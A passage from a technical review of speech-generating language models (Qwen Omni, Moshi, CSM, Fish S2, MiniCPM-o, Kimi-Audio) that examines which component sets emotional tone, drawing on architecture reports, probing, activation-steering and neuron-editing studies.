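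The Talker also receives different input depending on whether the user types or speaks. If a user types that their dog has died, there is no audio, so the Talker gets no hidden states and has to infer a tone from the text. If the user says it aloud, the Talker gets the Thinker's processed version of their speech. The same reply could therefore sound different, even if the Thinker interpreted both messages equally well.

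The third consequence, which the team points out, is that the Thinker and the Talker can now have separate system prompts (the standing instructions an operator writes), one for the style of the text and one for the style of the audio. For example, an operator could ask for blunt wording in a warm voice. But each hidden state in a transformer of this kind can depend on everything earlier in the sequence, and the Thinker's system prompt normally comes before the user's speech. The audio features could therefore carry some information from that prompt to the Talker. The report contains no test of how separate the two controls are.

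The team made the change partly so that outside software, such as the safety filters mentioned earlier, could replace the Thinker's text. Under the old design, the replacement words would have arrived with hidden states that belonged to different words. The team also wanted the Talker to have audio features for tasks like speech translation, where the translated voice should keep the prosody and timbre of the original. That is a good reason to pass them on, but in conversation the Talker needs to respond to the user's tone rather than copy it, since a user whose voice is shaking with grief doesn't want a reply in the same tone.

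The audio features may also contain little information about emotion. Speech recognition made up 90% of the training data for the encoder that produces them, and transcribing speech correctly rarely depends on the speaker's mood. But later training updated all of the Thinker's parameters on a wider mix of audio, so the encoder could have learned to retain more emotional information.

### Are tokens and embeddings "information-equivalent"?

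The team's main argument for dropping the text representations is that, for text, discrete tokens and embeddings are "effectively information-equivalent". Whether this is true depends on what "embeddings" means.

A text token and its fixed embedding carry the same information. The model stores the embeddings in a table with one row per token, so as long as no two rows are identical, the table is enough to convert a token to its embedding and back. Qwen3-Omni has 151,643 regular text tokens, so either form holds at most about 17 bits. But this equivalence doesn't justify removing the hidden states, because Qwen2.5-Omni supplied both hidden states and fixed embeddings to serve different purposes.

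For hidden states, write $c$ for everything before the reply, including the Thinker's system prompt and the user's audio. Write $t_{\le i}$ for the reply's tokens up to position $i$, $e_i$ for the embedding of token $t_i$, and $h_i$ for a hidden state at that position. Then, with $H$ again measuring uncertainty:

$$H(e_i \mid t_i) = 0 \qquad H(h_i \mid t_{\le i}) > 0 \qquad H(h_i \mid c,\, t_{\le i}) = 0$$

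The first equation applies to fixed embeddings. The second holds for any normal range of conversations, because "I'm sorry to hear that" produces different hidden states after news of a death than after news of a cancelled lunch. The reply's tokens alone are therefore not equivalent to the hidden states.

The third equation is the best case for the Qwen team. A transformer computes its hidden states from its input and has no other memory. The only randomness in the reply comes from sampling tokens, and the Talker receives those tokens. So if the Talker also had all of $c$, the Thinker's hidden states would add no information about how the reply should sound.

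The Talker can receive all the relevant messages without receiving the conclusion they imply. Suppose a user types that their dog Rex is going for a scan, and twenty messages later types, "We said goodbye this morning." The Thinker replies, "Thank you for telling me." To voice that reply gently, the model has to connect the scan with the goodbye. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Thinker's hidden states, which the Talker receives, may already contain the conclusion that Rex has died. In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker has every message it needs but has to infer this again, using about 0.3 billion parameters per token compared with the Thinker's 3 billion.

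The Talker could probably work out the right tone by itself in obvious cases. A small language model can recognize that "my dog died" is sad, and the words of the reply usually give a strong hint. The Talker should lose most when the reply is bland and the reason for its tone takes some reasoning to find. It needs only those of the Thinker's conclusions that affect the voice, and it could learn to infer them from enough recorded dialogue.

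The Talker can only recompute information from input it receives. The team writes that the Talker shares the full conversational history, but when the two components have separate system prompts, that history presumably excludes the Thinker's. If an operator tells the Thinker to play a sulky teenager and the user types a question, the Talker may receive only the word "Fine" and could interpret it as agreement. The operator would then have to describe the character in the Talker's prompt too.

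So the argument is sound for fixed embeddings and, in principle, for hidden states if the Talker has the same input as the Thinker. But it doesn't address the same team's point from six months earlier that hidden states help a Talker anticipate tone. Anticipating tone means predicting it from the conversation so far, which depends more on computing power and training than on information.

### Qwen3.5-Omni: a prompt for the voice

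The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (April 2026) lists much the same inputs to the Talker: earlier text tokens, multimodal representations and the text of the current reply as it arrives. It doesn't list hidden states for the text, so the Talker presumably still doesn't receive them. The previous report said that speech synthesis must adapt prosody, loudness and emotion to the conversation. The new one says that the Talker does this, but gives no measurements to support the claim.

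The new prompt that specifies the Talker's voice can contain a written description, a sequence of audio codes from a sample recording, or both. The team says this allows finer control than the single vector that many systems use to identify a speaker. But a sample recording also captures the speaker's mood. If an operator supplies a clip of someone sounding tired, the Talker might sound tired in every conversation. The recording, rather than the Thinker or the dialogue, would then set a default style in the sense of the previous section.

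The team also changed how text reaches the Talker. Qwen3-Omni had separate tracks for text and speech. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a method called ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment) puts both in one sequence, with a limit on how far the speech can get ahead. If a whole reply has $T$ text tokens and $S$ speech tokens, then at any point where $t$ text tokens and $s$ speech tokens have appeared:

$$\frac{s}{t} \le \frac{S}{T}$$

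If a reply has 6 text tokens and 18 speech tokens, the ratio is 3, so after two text tokens the Talker can produce at most 6 speech tokens before it needs more text. The text has no such limit and can get far ahead of the speech. Seeing more of the sentence before voicing it should help the Talker choose a suitable tone and place the stress, but ARIA's stated purpose was mostly to prevent skipped words, mispronunciations and misread numbers. The abstract also credits ARIA with better prosody, but without a comparison with ARIA turned off.

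Users can also ask aloud for a different volume, speed or emotion. The report doesn't specify whether the Talker receives such a request as text, as audio features, or as something the Thinker adds.

### What Qwen3.8-Omni discloses

The Qwen team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026) is mainly about agents that edit video and use tools, and it describes the Talker only briefly. The Talker keeps the speech tokens, voice prompt and ARIA from Qwen3.5-Omni. The renderer produces audio at 48 kHz instead of 24 kHz, which improves the high frequencies.

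The team describes the connection only by saying that the Talker consumes "streamed Thinker outputs" and adapts to "rich contextual representations" from the Thinker. Either phrase could include hidden states for the text. A figure caption says the Talker receives high-level representations directly from the Thinker, but the same sentence appears in all four reports, including the one for Qwen3-Omni, whose main text says the Talker does not receive such representations of the text. The inputs are most likely the same as in Qwen3.5-Omni, since the team describes the design as inherited and announces no change to them.

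| Model | What the Talker receives | Routes open to the voice | Routes closed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (March 2025) | Hidden states, embeddings of the sampled text, shared history | Words; hidden states for the reply and for the user's input | No separate Talker prompt described |
| Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) | Text tokens, audio and visual features, shared history, own system prompt | Words; features of the user's audio and video; Talker prompt | Hidden states for text closed |
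| Qwen3.5-Omni (April 2026) | Earlier text, multimodal representations, streamed reply, voice prompt | Words; multimodal representations; voice prompt with description or sample | Hidden states for text not listed, presumably closed |
| Qwen3.8-Omni (September 2026) | "Streamed Thinker outputs", contextual representations, voice prompt | Words; voice prompt; probably multimodal representations | Hidden states for text undisclosed |

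### How the Talker learns to use its inputs

The Talker learns to use the information it receives only if doing so improves its predictions in training. In the first stage of training, Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker learned to continue recorded dialogues by predicting the next speech token. If people in those recordings tend to sound gentle after bad news, the Talker can predict their speech better by using signs of bad news in any of its inputs. The Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report says this stage taught the Talker to match prosody, emotion and accent to the context.

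The second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. The team ranked outputs by word errors and wrong pauses at punctuation, so a flat reading with correct words and pauses would score perfectly. The last stage tuned the Talker to particular speakers. The disclosed rewards therefore barely measured emotion, and any ability the Talker had to choose a suitable tone came from imitation.

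It is less clear whether training the Talker also changed the Thinker. The team describes the architecture as jointly trained end to end, but the section on training the Talker doesn't settle the question. If errors in the speech changed the Thinker's parameters, its hidden states could have learned to carry tone for the Talker. If the team froze the Thinker while training the Talker, the hidden states would carry tone only as a by-product of understanding the input and predicting text. The answer is directly relevant to Wang and colleagues' complaint that hidden states trained to predict text are poorly suited to expressive speech.

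The later recipes are larger, and the disclosed goals gradually reach beyond correct words.

- The team trained Qwen3-Omni's Talker on hundreds of millions of speech examples with multimodal context, then on cleaner data and longer conversations, then on preference pairs in many languages, and finally on specific speakers.
- For Qwen3.5-Omni, it used more than 20 million hours of speech and added tasks in which the Talker follows instructions about how to speak. Human annotators supplied the preferences, though the report doesn't mention what they listened for.
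- Qwen3.8-Omni has five stages. One trains separate experts for different languages and distils them into a single Talker to reduce foreign accents. In the last, the team first aligns the Thinker with human preferences and then trains the Talker by reinforcement learning, with reward signals from the Thinker.

That last step lets the Thinker influence the voice through training, which a diagram of the running model wouldn't show. If the Thinker rewards a sympathetic voice after bad news, it shapes the tone of future replies even when every hidden-state connection is cut. An experimenter who patches or removes hidden states would miss this influence and attribute the tone to the Talker. The team doesn't disclose what the Thinker's reward measures, so it may concern only accuracy.

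### What the Qwen team measured

None of the four reports contains an ablation that isolates an input's effect on emotion. The statements that hidden states convey tone, or that the Talker adjusts emotion to context, give reasons for a design or describe its purpose.

The speech tests mostly measure whether the words are right and whether the voice resembles the target speaker. On the English part of SEED, a standard test set, the word error rate fell from 2.33% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 1.39% for Qwen3-Omni, 1.26% for Qwen3.5-Omni and 0.89% for Qwen3.8-Omni. Removing the text states evidently didn't stop the Talker from speaking clearly. But the test supplies a sentence to read and a voice to imitate, without any conversation, so it couldn't detect whether the Talker had become worse at matching its tone to the context. The Qwen2.5-Omni report compares the Talker before and after preference training,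 but it also uses word error rate, which fell from 7.97% to 6.54% on the hardest sentences.

Qwen3.8-Omni comes closest to measuring delivery. On the team's in-house test of 20 speaking styles, the model produced the requested style 95.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Qwen3.5-Omni and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 TTS Flash. This is good evidence that the newer system can change its delivery on request, but little evidence about which component chooses the delivery when nobody requests a style. The improvement is also hard to attribute to one component because the team changed the Thinker, the Talker's training and the renderer at the same time.

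The same problem affects any comparison between Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker no longer receives the text's hidden states, but it also determines more of the sound, because it predicts several codebooks per frame and a light convolutional decoder replaces the flow-matching renderer. If one model sounded more sympathetic than the other, any of these changes could be the reason. A controlled test would train two Talkers on the same Thinker and the same data, supply the text's hidden states to only one of them, and have both voice identical scripts after sad and neutral conversations.

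## Is emotion set in Moshi's main transformer or further downstream?

Editing the hidden states of Moshi's backbone can make it sound sadder while the text of the reply stays fixed, so the backbone can influence emotion independently of the words. The study that found this did not edit Moshi's speech-token generator, so it can't show which of the two has more influence. Swapping experiments on two text-to-speech models with a similar design go further toward comparing the components, but they tested the intonation of questions and statements rather than emotion.

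### One frame of speech, step by step

Moshi's backbone, the Temporal Transformer, has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers. Défossez and colleagues initialized it from Helium, their own text language model, and then trained it on audio. For each frame, its input is the previous frame's 17 tokens: one text token, eight codes for Moshi's own voice and eight for the user's. Moshi looks up a learned vector for each token and adds all 17 together, so the backbone receives the words and both voices as one vector. It can draw on about four minutes of conversation.

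As described earlier, the resulting context vector gives the next text token and then guides the Depth Transformer, a much smaller network with six layers, as it picks the frame's audio codes. Write $V_s$ for all the tokens of frame $s$ and $V_{s,k}$ for the $k$-th of them, with the text token first. The context vector $z_s$ and the scores $\ell_{s,k}$ for each audio code are:

$$z_s = \text{Temporal}(V_0, \ldots, V_{s-1}) \qquad \ell_{s,k} = \text{Depth}(z_s, V_{s,1}, \ldots, V_{s,k-1})$$

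Moshi's Temporal Transformer reads every audio code from both speakers, and its context vector is the starting point for every code Moshi produces. *RetroThinker* (2026), a later paper on reasoning in speech models, describes the Temporal Transformer as predicting the text and the Depth Transformer as predicting the audio. That is accurate about their outputs, but it can make the Temporal Transformer sound as if it works only with text.

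In the second formula, the Depth Transformer receives only the context vector and the tokens already chosen for the current frame, with no direct input from earlier frames. It therefore receives at most one piece of a word at a time, whereas Qwen's Talker can infer sympathy from "I'm sorry to hear that" because it receives the sentence and the conversation. If Moshi speaks gently for a whole reply because the user's dog has died, the information that made it speak gently must have come through the context vectors.

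This means the backbone carries information about emotion, but random sampling in the Depth Transformer could still determine which emotion is expressed. The Depth Transformer could also add a default style, for example by favouring bright-sounding codes in every conversation.

A short delay gives the Temporal Transformer, Moshi's backbone, more influence over the sound. In the finished model, the seven acoustic codes for a stretch of speech come one frame after its semantic code, so the Temporal Transformer has already read the semantic code when the Depth Transformer picks the acoustic ones. Défossez and colleagues found that this kind of delay greatly improved the generated speech, because it let the Temporal Transformer model how the two types of code depend on each other.

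The backbone also controls part of the timing through the text stream. If "sorry" lasts six frames, the stream might contain one token for the word, four padding tokens, and a marker showing that the next word is about to start. About 65% of the text tokens in English conversation are padding. Forcing the marker makes Moshi start talking immediately. In a text-to-speech version of the model, Défossez and colleagues regulate the speaking rate by making padding more likely when there is too little of it. Someone monitoring the inner monologue can therefore see some of the rhythm as well as the words.

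### How Moshi learned its speaking styles

The hidden states that the Qwen2.5-Omni Talker receives may have been trained only to predict text. Moshi's context vectors were also trained to predict speech, because Défossez and colleagues trained both transformers on the audio, giving the text token and the audio codes equal weight overall. During pre-training on 7 million hours of recordings, they also hid the text tokens 30% of the time, so the model had to learn to predict speech without them.

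In the last stage of training, Moshi learned both its voice and its speaking styles from synthetic speech. An actor recorded monologues in more than 70 styles, and a text-to-speech system used the actor's voice to generate Moshi's side of more than 20,000 hours of conversation. The published list of styles has 92 entries, including "sympathetic", "sarcastic", "whispering" and "pirate".

Some of these conversations contain instructions about the voice. In one type, the user asks for a sentence, monologue or poem about a random subject in a random style, such as an angry poem about an animal. In another, Moshi plays a character, such as a relieved astronaut or an annoyed detective at a party.

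The random pairings are more useful for locating where tone is set. The subject doesn't predict the style, so the model has to use the request in the user's audio, which only the Temporal Transformer receives. If Moshi then speaks angrily, the context vectors must differ between a request for an angry voice and a request for a calm one. The role-plays show less because their words already suggest the tone. For example, the detective calls the party "mind-numbingly dull", which a competent reader would say in an annoyed voice without being asked to.

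Défossez and colleagues do not report how often Moshi speaks in the requested style. The training data therefore shows what was useful for the backbone to learn, but other evidence is needed to show whether it learned it.

### Can a probe read emotion in the backbone?

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) looked for emotion in the Temporal Transformer's hidden states and then tried to control it. Kuli used recordings from ESD, an emotional speech dataset in which ten English speakers sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or neutral.

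Kuli converted each recording into Mimi codes and wrote them into Moshi's output in place of the codes the Depth Transformer would have generated. Kuli also put the transcript into the inner monologue at the same time, so the Temporal Transformer received the same kind of input it would have received if Moshi had just spoken the sentence in that person's voice. Kuli saved the hidden states from the last few frames of each recording, trained a probe on them using 60 clips per emotion, and tested it only on speakers who were not in the training clips.

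The probe identified the correct emotion out of five 47% of the time at the first layer and 61% at its best layer, about a third of the way through the network. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Between two emotions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, accuracy reached 97% for sadness and surprise. Anger and happiness were the hardest pair to tell apart, with 57% accuracy at the first layer and 77% at best.

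The Temporal Transformer retains some of the emotion in the speech it receives, and the later layers make it easier for a probe to detect. But these results can't show that Moshi chose an emotion, because Kuli supplied the recordings. A probe trained directly on the audio codes would have shown how much of the accuracy was possible before the transformer processed the codes, but Kuli doesn't report one.

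Kuli also removed the override at the end of each recording and let Moshi continue by itself, which comes closer to testing its own choices. A classifier, emotion2vec+ large, assigned each emotion a probability. Anger averaged 0.073 in continuations of angry recordings, compared with 0.001 in Moshi's replies in ordinary dialogue. Sadness averaged 0.314 after sad recordings, compared with 0.113 in ordinary dialogue. Some of the emotion may therefore persist, but about 85% of the continuations contained too little speech to score, which left only 14 to 16 clips per emotion.

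### Steering emotion while the text stays fixed

For steering, Kuli used 800 clips per emotion to compute a direction for each layer, again as the emotion's average hidden state minus the neutral one. Kuli added these directions to the outputs of layers 0, 8 and 24 at every frame once speech began. The added directions were about 30%, 22% and 7% of the hidden state's typical size at those layers, respectively. Kuli did not change the Depth Transformer, the codec or the other 29 layers.

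In the main test, Moshi spoke 720 short sentences with emotionally neutral content. Kuli forced each sentence through the inner monologue, so the steering could not change the text. The table shows the classifier's average scores. Without steering, the word error rate was 24.3%.

| Requested emotion | Score before steering | Score after steering | Strongest rival emotion after steering | Word error rate after steering |
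|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.001 | 0.177 | Happy, 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happy | 0.163 | 0.481 | Surprised, 0.276 | 61.8% |
| Sad | 0.035 | 0.650 | Happy, 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprised | 0.004 | 0.136 | Happy, 0.463 | 71.5% |

Steering toward sadness worked very well. Steering toward anger or surprise also had a large effect, but the voice usually ended up sounding happy. The sad voice probably isn't sadder than real sad speech, although it scored higher than the 0.448 that Kuli gives for real sad recordings. The test of Moshi discarded clips that contained little speech, but Kuli did not when scoring those recordings. Another set of real sad recordings scored 0.720 with such clips discarded.

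Steering with random directions of the same size barely changed the emotion. Across four of them, the neutral score stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.60 without steering and at most 0.13 with the emotion directions. An arbitrary disturbance of the backbone is therefore not enough to change the emotion this much.

The sad voice was also much slower. The average amount of voiced sound rose from 1.98 to 3.59 seconds, although some of the increase could be garbled or repeated speech. The classifier tends to label silence as sad, but the increase in voiced sound makes silence a less likely explanation for the sad score. A silent ending can't explain the score either, because it had already reached 0.361 in the first 1.2 seconds of the clips.

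The pushes enter before the model splits into text and audio outputs. When the text is forced, they can reach the voice only through the context vectors (and through the codes that return to the backbone at the next frame). This is direct evidence that the backbone can affect delivery without changing the words.

Kuli repeated the test in free dialogue, where Moshi received 250 emotional clips and generated its own replies. Anger rose from 0.001 to 0.189 and surprise from 0.025 to 0.143, much as before. But sadness rose only from 0.113 to 0.313, and happiness only from 0.234 to 0.331. Moshi's replies were short, and Kuli had to discard 58 to 71% of them. The steering clearly works outside the forced-text setting, though it seems much weaker there for sadness and happiness.

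The main weakness is the number of word errors. Forcing the text keeps the inner monologue the same, but the voice may still say different words. The word error rate was 51% for sadness and 72% for surprise, so the classifier was scoring quite different speech before and after steering. Some of the change in its scores could come from slurred or broken words.

Kuli attributes part of the high error rate to the study's version of Moshi, whose weights were compressed to 8-bit integers to fit on a laptop. Défossez and colleagues found little loss of audio quality even at 4 bits, although they didn't test emotion or word errors in the audio. The forced text may be another cause, because ordinary Moshi gets each forced word only when it is time to say it. The text-to-speech version of Moshi that Défossez and colleagues built got the text two seconds ahead of the audio, and its word error rate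 was 4.7%, though on a different set of sentences.

All the emotion scores come from one classifier, and no people listened to the recordings. Kuli's second measure compares the steered voice with real recordings of each emotion, but it uses representations from the same classifier, so it isn't an independent check.

### Why angry steering mostly sounds happy

Much of the confusion arises because some emotions have similar directions. Kuli compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Kuli computed the two directions in each comparison from different halves of the speakers, so that the cosine would reflect shared emotions and not shared voices. At layer 24, the two versions of the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65. Angry and surprised had a cosine of 0.60, so changing the emotion as well as the speakers lowered the cosine only slightly.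 Happy and surprised were just as close. The sad direction was much less similar to the others.

Anger, happiness and surprise are all energetic emotions, so the shared part may mostly represent energy. Kuli tested its role by removing some of it. If $s$ is the shared direction and $v$ is the direction for one emotion, the edited version is:

$$v(\beta) = v - (1 - \beta)(v \cdot s)\,s$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ leaves the direction unchanged, and $\beta = 0$ removes all of the shared part. Removing all of it reduced the angry score from 0.184 to 0.016, so the angry direction depends on the shared part. Removing half of it raised the angry score to 0.288 and cut the happy score from 0.334 to 0.162. The surprise score only got worse. The sadness score barely changed, as expected, because the sadness direction contains little of the shared part.

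The half-removed version is the study's best evidence that delivery can change while the words stay the same. Its anger score rose from nearly zero to 0.288, while its word error rate was 22.6%, slightly below the 24.7% for the same test without steering. Garbled words are therefore unlikely to explain the higher anger score.

A probe could separate the three energetic emotions 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the backbone does distinguish them to some extent despite the confusion. Subtracting one average from another is a crude way to find a control for anger, and a better method might work where this one failed.

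Even a better method would show only that edits in the main transformer can change the emotion, not where Moshi normally sets it. Kuli didn't try similar edits in the Depth Transformer, which might work as well or better.

### Swapping the parts in CSM and Fish S2

In *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) tested the connection between two such transformers in two text-to-speech models, Sesame's CSM and Fish Audio's S2. In both models, a large backbone passes a hidden state to a small depth model at every frame. CSM uses the same codec as Moshi, with 32 codebooks instead of 8.

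Moshi differs from CSM and S2 mainly in what each part of the model predicts. Moshi's backbone predicts the text token through its output layer, and the Depth Transformer predicts all the audio codes. In CSM and S2, the backbone predicts the first audio code by passing its hidden state through a simple output layer, and the depth model predicts the rest.

Vigneaux and Cole studied intonation rather than emotion. They had each model say three short sentences in ten voices, ending in either a full stop or a question mark. This gave 90 matched pairs per model. The recordings in each pair had the same words and voice but usually a different melody on the last word. They then swapped parts of the computation for that word. In the table, a score of 0 means the melody stayed the same, and 1 means it changed completely to the other recording's melody.

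| What they took from the other recording | CSM | Fish S2 |
|---|---|---|
| All the codes picked by the depth model | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| The first code of each frame | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Nothing, but they ran the depth model again | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| The backbone's hidden states, then they ran the depth model again | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| The first codes, then they ran the depth model again | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The first row shows that the melody passes through the depth model's codes, but not where it originates. The fourth row shows that it comes from the backbone's hidden states. When given the other recording's hidden states, the depth model turned statements into questions and vice versa.

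The third row is a version of the selection test described earlier. A new random draw changed 95 to 99% of the depth model's codes, but about as many recordings ended with rising pitch as before. For this contrast, the depth model seems to fill in the details of a melody that its input has already determined.

The backbone reads its earlier output, so its hidden state late in a rising word partly reflects the rise so far, including the depth model's earlier choices. A probe could barely tell questions from statements at the start of the last word (56% in CSM and 55% in S2), but over the whole word it reached 86% and 93%. The copied states may therefore contain a record of the melody as well as a plan for it. Still, the contrast must start in the backbone, since the depth model never receives the punctuation mark.

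Chance also has some influence when the whole model runs. When the recordings were regenerated with new random draws, 20% of CSM's statements and 15% of S2's switched between a flat or falling ending and a rising one. For questions, the figures were 7% and 3%, so a full stop evidently constrains the melody less than a question mark does.

Vigneaux and Cole then steered the backbone's final hidden state and, like Kuli, left the depth model unedited. They computed the steering direction from recordings of people imitating rising and falling melodies, with no punctuation in the transcripts. Steering toward a rise moved 56% of CSM's statements and 72% of S2's across the boundary, and steering toward a fall moved 56% of CSM's questions and 57% of S2's. The predicted naturalness of the speech hardly changed, though voices steered toward a fall became somewhat rougher.

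The control was coarse, as it was for anger in Moshi. When statements were steered toward a rise, most ended on a high, level pitch, and only 11% in CSM and 1% in S2 reached the full rising melody that the direction represented. Steering reliably changed the pitch at the end of the word but not the accent on its stressed syllable.

Two other results help interpret Kuli's study. A probe separated CSM's questions from its statements with 83 to 88% accuracy, but pushing the hidden states along the probe's own direction hardly changed the melody. A component can therefore contain information in a form that one method reads well but another can't use for control. The directions computed from human recordings also resembled those computed from the models' own speech, with cosine similarities of 0.66 in CSM and 0.44 in S2. Recordings with shuffled labels rarely gave more than 0.31 and 0.19, respectively.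 So writing human speech into a model of this kind can reveal something about the states it uses when it generates its own speech, at least for intonation.

This result is limited evidence about emotion in Moshi, because a question mark is an explicit instruction that affects one word, while a sympathetic tone has to come from the conversation and last for a whole reply. But the same experiment should be possible in Moshi, because its Depth Transformer also starts afresh at every frame. A researcher could force the same text after a sad conversation and a neutral one, swap the context vectors, and rerun only the Depth Transformer. Repeating this with different random draws would show how much of the emotion the context vectors had already determined.

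### How much emotion gets through Mimi?

The listener hears only what the codec can reproduce, whatever the transformers predict. With the seven acoustic codebooks Moshi uses, Mimi should reproduce the melody of a question well enough. When Vigneaux and Cole swapped CSM's first seven acoustic codebooks, the melody changed as much as when they swapped all 31. Swapping the semantic codes had no effect on the melody, which supports Volhejn's view that those codes don't contain intonation. However, Moshi's training gave each semantic code 100 times the weight of an acoustic one. The seven acoustic codes together received less than 7% of the weight on the audio, so Moshi may have learned intonation less thoroughly than pronunciation.

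Mimi seems to preserve anger less well than happiness, surprise or sadness. Kuli replaced Moshi's own codes with those from 100 real recordings per emotion, then compared the resulting audio with the originals. This tests Mimi alone because it bypasses the Depth Transformer's choices. The angry score fell from 0.791 to 0.315, or 40% of the original, and much of the lost probability went to neutral. Happiness kept 85% of its score, surprise 77% and sadness 65%.

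The codec, Mimi, could therefore account for part of the weak steering toward anger. Steered anger reached 25% of the score for real angry speech but 56% of the score for angry speech that had passed through Mimi. After Kuli removed half of the shared direction, steered anger scored 0.288, close to the 0.315 for angry speech passed through Mimi. By contrast, Mimi preserved most of the surprise, but steering toward surprise scored only 0.136, so the codec can't explain that failure.

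These percentages aren't hard limits on what Moshi can express. Mimi's encoder picks codes to match a particular recording, and other codes might decode to angrier speech. For sadness, steered speech scored higher (0.650) than real sad speech that had passed through Mimi (0.470).

The classifier may also exaggerate the loss. Défossez and colleagues found that automatic scores were a poor guide to how Mimi sounds. One version of the codec scored 1.84 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original audio and another scored 2.82, but listeners rated the first 81 out of 100 and the second 59. Those listeners judged audio quality, so people might still agree with the classifier about anger.

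If the loss is real, it probably affects the transformers too, because they learned to speak from Mimi-encoded audio. Moshi's angry training conversations came from a text-to-speech version of the same system, so that speech had already been through the codec once. Kuli's angry direction also comes from Mimi-encoded recordings. Some of the backbone's apparent trouble with anger could therefore come from the codec.

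## What happens when emotion-linked neurons are changed on either side?

Amplifying emotion-linked neurons in the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni makes the model somewhat more likely to produce an emotion the user asks for. Amplifying neurons chosen the same way in its speech synthesis module has no clear effect. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* and concluded that the backbone is the better place to control emotion. These tests compare the two components more directly than Kuli's work, which edited only Moshi's backbone. They don't settle where the tone is decided, partly because the same edit to the backbone of another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, had no clear effect either.

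### How MiniCPM-o and Kimi-Audio produce speech

The study covers Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and two models with different architectures. MiniCPM-o 4.5, from the open-source group OpenBMB, is close to the Thinker-Talker design. Its 36-layer backbone produces only text, at 3 to 4 tokens per second of speech. A much smaller 20-layer transformer generates 25 speech tokens per second, and a flow-matching renderer turns them into sound. For each text token, this speech-token generator receives the sum of its own embedding of the token and the backbone's hidden state, which a small network first reduces from 4,096 numbers to 768.

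Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, write that the backbone encodes the prosodic decisions in advance, which leaves the small generator mainly with modelling speech. They give this as a reason for the design but report no experiment that removes the backbone's hidden states. Their training recipe makes the claim plausible. They first froze the backbone while the generator learned to use its hidden states, then trained all the parts together, so errors in the speech could also change the backbone.

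Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio is a single transformer that splits into two branches above its shared lower layers, according to the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025). One branch predicts text tokens and the other predicts 12.5 speech tokens per second. The Kimi team took the shared layers and the text branch from a text model, Qwen2.5 7B, and trained the speech branch from scratch. Both kinds of token are fed into the next step, and the speech starts six tokens, or about half a second, after the text. A flow-matching model and a vocoder then produce the sound.

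In Kimi-Audio, the shared layers can therefore affect the tone directly, but the text branch can affect it only through the words it picks.

### From a neutral recording to a sad one

Zhao and colleagues tested each model on emotional voice conversion. They gave it a neutral recording from ESD, the dataset Kuli used, and asked it to repeat the sentence in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. The test set had 1,500 recordings for each requested emotion. They evaluated the outputs with emotion2vec+large, the classifier from Kuli's study, and with Qwen3-Omni, which classified the audio as one of five emotions.

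Before any editing, the models often failed to express the requested emotion. On average, emotion2vec detected it in 25% of outputs from both Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, and in 2% of those from MiniCPM-o. (The Kimi-Audio figure is recomputed from the results for the four emotions because the published average appears to be a misprint.) Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded in 52% of cases for sadness but only 0.13% for anger (2 of 1,500).

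Some of these failures may come from the prompts. MiniCPM-o scored 82.1 on Cui and colleagues' different ESD test of emotion control, compared with 53.4 for the text-to-speech model CosyVoice2, so it can apparently express these emotions under other conditions. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Omni* documentation says that audio output may not work as expected unless the system prompt is a particular sentence about being a virtual human. Zhao and colleagues used a system prompt about converting emotion but don't say whether it included that sentence.

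### How the researchers chose the neurons

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes one position at a time. In these models the block is gated. It computes two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, passes $u$ through a nonlinear function $\phi$ to get the gate values $g$, and uses those to scale $v$:

$$g = \phi(u) \qquad \text{output} = W(g \odot v)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $W$ is a learned matrix. A "neuron" in this study is one entry of $g$. The Thinker in Qwen2.5-Omni has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons each, or about 530,000 in total.

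Zhao and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was active (above zero) while the model produced speech. They used only successful conversions, with at most 50 per emotion. A conversion was successful if the classifier labeled the speech with the requested emotion and the word error rate was under 0.15.

The word errors are measured on the text the model generated alongside the audio, not on a transcript of the audio. The filter therefore removes outputs in which the model changed the sentence, refused or rambled, but not those in which the voice mispronounced the right words.

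They then compared four rules for picking neurons. The simplest takes the neurons that are most often active for the emotion. An entropy rule first looks for neurons whose activity is unevenly spread across emotions, then takes the most active of those. A third rule measures how far a neuron's activity for one emotion is from its average over all four. The contrastive margin assigns each neuron to the emotion for which it is most active, and scores it by its lead over the runner-up:

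$$\Delta = P^{(1)} - P^{(2)}$$

Here $P^{(1)}$ and $P^{(2)}$ are the neuron's highest and second-highest activation rates. Suppose three neurons have these invented rates:

| Neuron | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised | Distance from average for sad | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.015 | 0.01 (sad) |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 (sad) |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.02 (surprised) |

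The simplest rule selects neuron A for sadness, even though A is active nearly all the time whatever the emotion. The distance from the average selects C, whose activity drops in sad speech, so amplifying C might well make the voice less sad. The margin selects B, with a score of 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. The margin also worked best in practice, and Zhao and colleagues used it for most of their tests. They selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, which is about 2,650 neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker.

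While the model generated new speech, they changed the selected neurons in one of four ways:

- scaling, which multiplies each gate value by $1 + \alpha$
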